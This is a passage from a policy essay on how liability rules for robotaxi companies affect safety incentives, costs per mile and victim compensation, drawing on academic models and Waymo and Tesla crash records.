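| Courts | The parties a jury blames | Negligence or a defect | Strong for large claims, weak for small ones | American states, mostly by default |
| Permit condition | The permit holder | Unclear: bad driving, or only the car's involvement | A reason to prevent every crash it must pay for | Apparently nobody, though Germany and Britain have similar laws |
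| Manufacturers' fund | Manufacturers, through assessments | That the injury arose from the vehicle's operation | A reason to prevent even crashes that are now unavoidable | Apparently nobody |
| Twice as safe | Often the victim or his insurer | A malfunction, or a fleet that fails the standard | Strong until the fleet passes, weaker afterward | Apparently nobody |

The two academic proposals that Changing Lanes cites for its permit condition offer it little support. Geistfeld would excuse companies from much of the liability that the newsletter wants them to accept. Abraham and Rabin want one federal rule with limited benefits, and they advise against letting manufacturers opt into it in the early years.

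### Whether accepting liability shows that a car is safe

The newsletter also proposes that regulators use the condition as a test of safety, which it calls a "hard, fast, and cheap sorting mechanism". The argument is that outsiders can't easily judge a driving system's engineering but can see whether a company will accept liability for it. A company confident in its system will agree, and one with doubts has reasons to refuse.

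It works only if accepting costs a dangerous company more than the permit is worth. Suppose two companies each plan to drive 10 million miles a year, and an average injury crash costs $50,000. The safer company has one injury crash per million miles, so it would pay $500,000 a year under full liability. The other has eight per million miles and would pay $4 million. If a permit is worth $2 million a year, only the safer company will accept, as the newsletter predicts. If it is worth $50 million, both will accept, and the regulator won't learn which is safer. The second case seems more realistic, because developers are competing for a market they expect to be enormous.

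A reckless company with little money might also accept. If it has $1 million and no insurance, it cannot pay out more than $1 million, however many people its cars injure. Insurance would help ensure that victims are paid, but it weakens the test. Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, points out that a manufacturer is under less pressure if it can still make money while paying a somewhat higher premium.

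Abraham and Rabin feared that if the scheme were voluntary, a manufacturer facing many lawsuits over one design might join the fund to save on legal costs instead of fixing the design. This objection is weaker against the newsletter's rule, which would save such a company less because it sets no limit on damages.

The newsletter's evidence is also thin. It compares only three companies, and its author had long believed a promise that one of them, Mercedes-Benz, seemed to make. A company can evidently send this signal without making a promise that would cost it money.

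A regulator may learn more when a company refuses liability than when it accepts, although a careful start-up might refuse because it cannot find an insurer. An independent insurer's price per mile and coverage limit are better evidence, since the insurer stands to lose its own money. But that price can understate the risk if insurers quote low to win early customers.

### Whether liability keeps useful cars off the road

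Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, worried that a car could save lives and still carry too much liability risk for a manufacturer to sell. They cite a federal study of 5,471 crashes, which attributed 5,096 mainly to drivers and only 130 to vehicles. When a car has no driver, the manufacturer becomes the most likely defendant in most of the crashes that still happen.

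They also expected manufacturers to lose most of those cases, because a jury would compare the car that crashed with a slightly better version that the claimant's expert had thought of afterward, rather than with the human driver it replaced. The cost of the improvement would seem small compared with a death or a serious injury.

They also did not expect a good overall record to help much. General Motors argued in the 1990s that its pickups with side-mounted fuel tanks were at least as safe overall as most vehicles. One jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages, though an appeals court later overturned the verdict.

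Congress limited liability for other useful products, including nuclear power in 1957 and childhood vaccines in 1986. Marchant and Lindor thought similar protection might be necessary for autonomous vehicles. They acknowledged that it would weaken the incentive to make small safety improvements, but suggested that accepting imperfect cars now might be better than waiting for perfect ones.

The fear that liability will deter developers looks exaggerated so far, at least for Waymo, which has expanded without special protection from lawsuits. Bryant Walker Smith, cited in Changing Lanes, notes that in 1993 most people thought systems such as adaptive cruise control would be uninsurable unless lawmakers limited liability, yet carmakers then sold them for 25 years. Abraham and Rabin add that the expected profits are too large for liability to deter many developers, and that regular payments into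 a fund would be easier to predict than verdicts.

According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, liability could even speed up the adoption of automated cars. If automakers paid for all crashes, the price of every car would include its expected crash costs, and safer automated cars would have a price advantage. But that advantage requires the makers of conventional cars to pay on the same terms. A rule that made only robotaxi companies pay for every crash would favor human-driven cars.

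A related worry is that strict liability favors companies as rich as Alphabet over start-ups. The newsletter attributes this argument to Marchant and Lindor, but they were writing about manufacturers in general. It responds that insurers can price liability that a company accepts in advance, whereas verdicts like *Benavides* are unpredictable.

That reply is only partly convincing. The permit condition would make it clearer who pays, but juries would still decide how much, and they could still add punitive damages. Fixed benefits would remove more of the uncertainty but would leave the most badly injured people worse off. A state that wanted to help start-ups could instead organize a shared insurance pool for small fleets.

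### A model of how drivers and manufacturers respond

*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) uses game theory to study how a liability rule changes the behavior of manufacturers and human drivers. In the model, a lawmaker sets one standard of care for autonomous vehicles and another for human drivers, aiming to minimize the total cost of crashes and precautions. A manufacturer then decides how much to spend on sensors, and human drivers decide how carefully to drive.

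When an autonomous vehicle and a human-driven one collide, the model divides the loss by this formula:

AV's share = (σ_A / c_A) ÷ (σ_A / c_A + σ_H / c_H)

Here σ is the standard of care the law sets, c is the care actually taken, and A and H stand for the autonomous vehicle and the human driver. If both face the same standard and the autonomous vehicle takes twice as much care as the human, its manufacturer pays a third of the loss. If the lawmaker then doubles the standard for autonomous vehicles alone, the manufacturer pays half.

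In the simulations, people drove less carefully around autonomous vehicles than around other humans because they relied on the machine to avoid a crash. The best rule was stricter on human drivers while autonomous vehicles made up less than half of traffic, and stricter on the manufacturer after that. In the early period, this rule led to slightly more crashes than equal standards did, because the lawmaker also counted the cost of precautions.

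Another version of the model, which bears directly on Marchant and Lindor's worry, allowed the market share of autonomous vehicles to fall as their crash losses rose. A rule much stricter on the manufacturer than on human drivers gave autonomous vehicles 36% of the market, compared with 28% under a rule much stricter on human drivers. Being stricter on the manufacturer led it to build safer cars, which reassured the public. But this result is partly built into the model, which makes demand depend on crash losses and leaves out the higher price that buyers might pay for better sensors.

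A legislator should not take percentages from this model. Di and colleagues chose many of its numbers for illustration, and it includes only one manufacturer, with one type of sensor, and no robotaxi operator. It assumes that drivers can always tell when they are facing an autonomous vehicle. It always divides losses by comparative negligence, so it doesn't test full liability or a compensation fund. The model is most useful for showing that a liability rule for robotaxi companies can also change how carefully other people drive.

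### What full liability would cost per mile

The basic calculation is simple:

expected payout per mile = crash rate × company's share × average payout

The "average payout" is the full loss from an average crash, before the parties divide it. In a hypothetical case where a company's share of that loss rises from one third to all of it, the company's cost triples unless crashes become rarer or less harmful. If the average loss stays the same, crashes must fall by two thirds to keep the cost level.

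| | One-third share | Full liability | Full liability, two thirds fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's share | One third | All | All |
| Average payout before division | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost per mile | 6 cents | 18 cents | 6 cents |

How far crashes must fall to keep a company's bill level depends heavily on the share of crash costs it already pays. A company that goes from paying 60% to paying everything needs only 40% fewer crashes. Vehicles were the main cause of only about 2.4% of the crashes in the federal study that Marchant and Lindor cite. If carmakers went from paying for those crashes to paying for all of them, crashes would have to fall by almost 98% to keep their bill level. Automation could therefore make the roads much safer and still cost manufacturers more. Unlike a carmaker, a robotaxi company no longer pays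 a driver and can put some of that saving toward claims.

Otuteye and colleagues calculate the number of injury claims in more detail. They divide the miles driven by the miles per collision, then multiply by the share of collisions in which the company bears any liability and by the chance that such a claim involves an injury. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles and has 100 collisions. If the company is liable in 40 of them and a quarter of those lead to injury claims, it faces 10 such claims. Under the broad reading of full liability, it would be liable in all 100 collisions and might face 25 injury claims.

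The average payout can change too. Otuteye and colleagues reduce it for slower fleets, using research in which the probability of injury is proportional to the square of speed. By that rule, the average payout would be 36% lower for a fleet averaging 20 mph than for vehicles averaging 25 mph. But payouts could rise if juries award more against a wealthy company than against an individual driver.

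### What the crash records show

Waymo appears to pass the two-thirds test. Its March 2026 safety update, which Changing Lanes summarizes, reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have in the same cities. If the average payout stayed the same, full liability at that crash rate would cost about 54% of what a one-third share costs at the human rate. For serious-injury crashes, the update reports a 92% reduction, and Tabarrok later gives 94%.

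In a study of insurance claims, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that Waymo's cars led to two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, while human-driven cars would have been expected to lead to about 26. Even allowing for chance in such a small number of claims, the reduction was probably at least 70%.

Tesla's early record, by contrast, is worse than its own benchmark for human drivers. By mid-March 2026, it had reported 15 robotaxi crashes over about 800,000 miles, or one every 53,000 miles (the newsletter says 57,000). The benchmark is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the service crashed about four times as often. With only 15 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 32,000 miles to one every 95,000, but even the lowest rate in that range is worse than the benchmark.

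| | Miles | Comparison group | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's safety update | 170.7 million, through December 2025 | Human drivers in the same cities | 92% fewer serious-injury crashes, 83% fewer with an airbag deployment, 82% fewer with any injury | Waymo's own analysis; human drivers do not report every crash |
| Swiss Re's claims study | 25.3 million | Insured human-driven cars in the same areas | Two injury claims against about 26 expected | Waymo took part; claims can arrive late and depend on blame |
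| Tesla's reported crashes | About 800,000, through mid-March 2026 | Tesla's benchmark for human drivers | About four times as many crashes | Few miles, some with safety monitors; the two counts may define a crash differently |

These results for Waymo and Tesla are not directly comparable. Waymo's percentages cover crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, while Tesla's 15 crashes include minor ones. Tesla's service has also changed since March, most visibly by adding the Cybercab.

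Koopman warns against counting only the crashes in which the robotaxi was at fault. A robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly may be hit from behind twice as often as a human-driven car without ever being at fault, and its passengers are still injured. In one real crash, a robotaxi turned left in front of a speeding car, and one person in each vehicle was hurt. The company put most of the blame on the other driver, although the turn was also a mistake. Koopman would publish the number of all crashes and the number of at-fault crashes, with independent reviewers assigning the blame.

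His warning applies especially to the Swiss Re study, because insurers usually pay liability claims only when their customer is at least partly to blame. Claims are therefore a reasonable guide to cost if a company pays only for its car's bad driving, but if it must pay for every crash, a legislator needs the count of all crashes.

Deaths are still too rare to show reliably whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. When Waymo had driven about 100 million miles, Koopman assigned it 0.47 of a death, counting a third of one death in a three-vehicle crash and a seventh of another in a seven-vehicle crash. He compared this with 0.63 for human drivers and called the two records roughly comparable. But 0.63 is the probability that human drivers would have at least one fatal crash over that distance. On his own assumption, the expected number is one, which makes Waymo's record look about twice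 as good. With so few deaths, that difference could be chance.

### Drafting the permit condition

For a state that has to act now, the permit condition is the most useful of the four rules, provided that lawmakers treat it as a way to pay victims and judge safety separately. They would need to settle several points that the newsletter leaves open:

- *The trigger.* The company should pay when its system's driving contributed to the injury, whether or not the victim can prove a defect. A robotaxi that was properly stopped when another car hit it would owe nothing.
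- *The victim's own fault.* Comparative fault should still apply. Otherwise the company would pay in full for a cyclist who rode without lights.
- *Other wrongdoers.* The company should pay the victim first and pursue the others itself. Suppose a jury assigns 50% of a $200,000 loss to the robotaxi, 30% to an illegally parked trucker and 20% to the cyclist. The company would pay the cyclist $160,000 and then try to recover $60,000 from the trucker.
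- *Proof of funds.* The required insurance should grow with the fleet. A $5 million policy may be ample for ten cars, but it is very little for 3,000.
- *Records.* The company should report every crash and every payout, including those it blames on someone else. The state could then check whether the rule was paying victims and whether crashes were falling.
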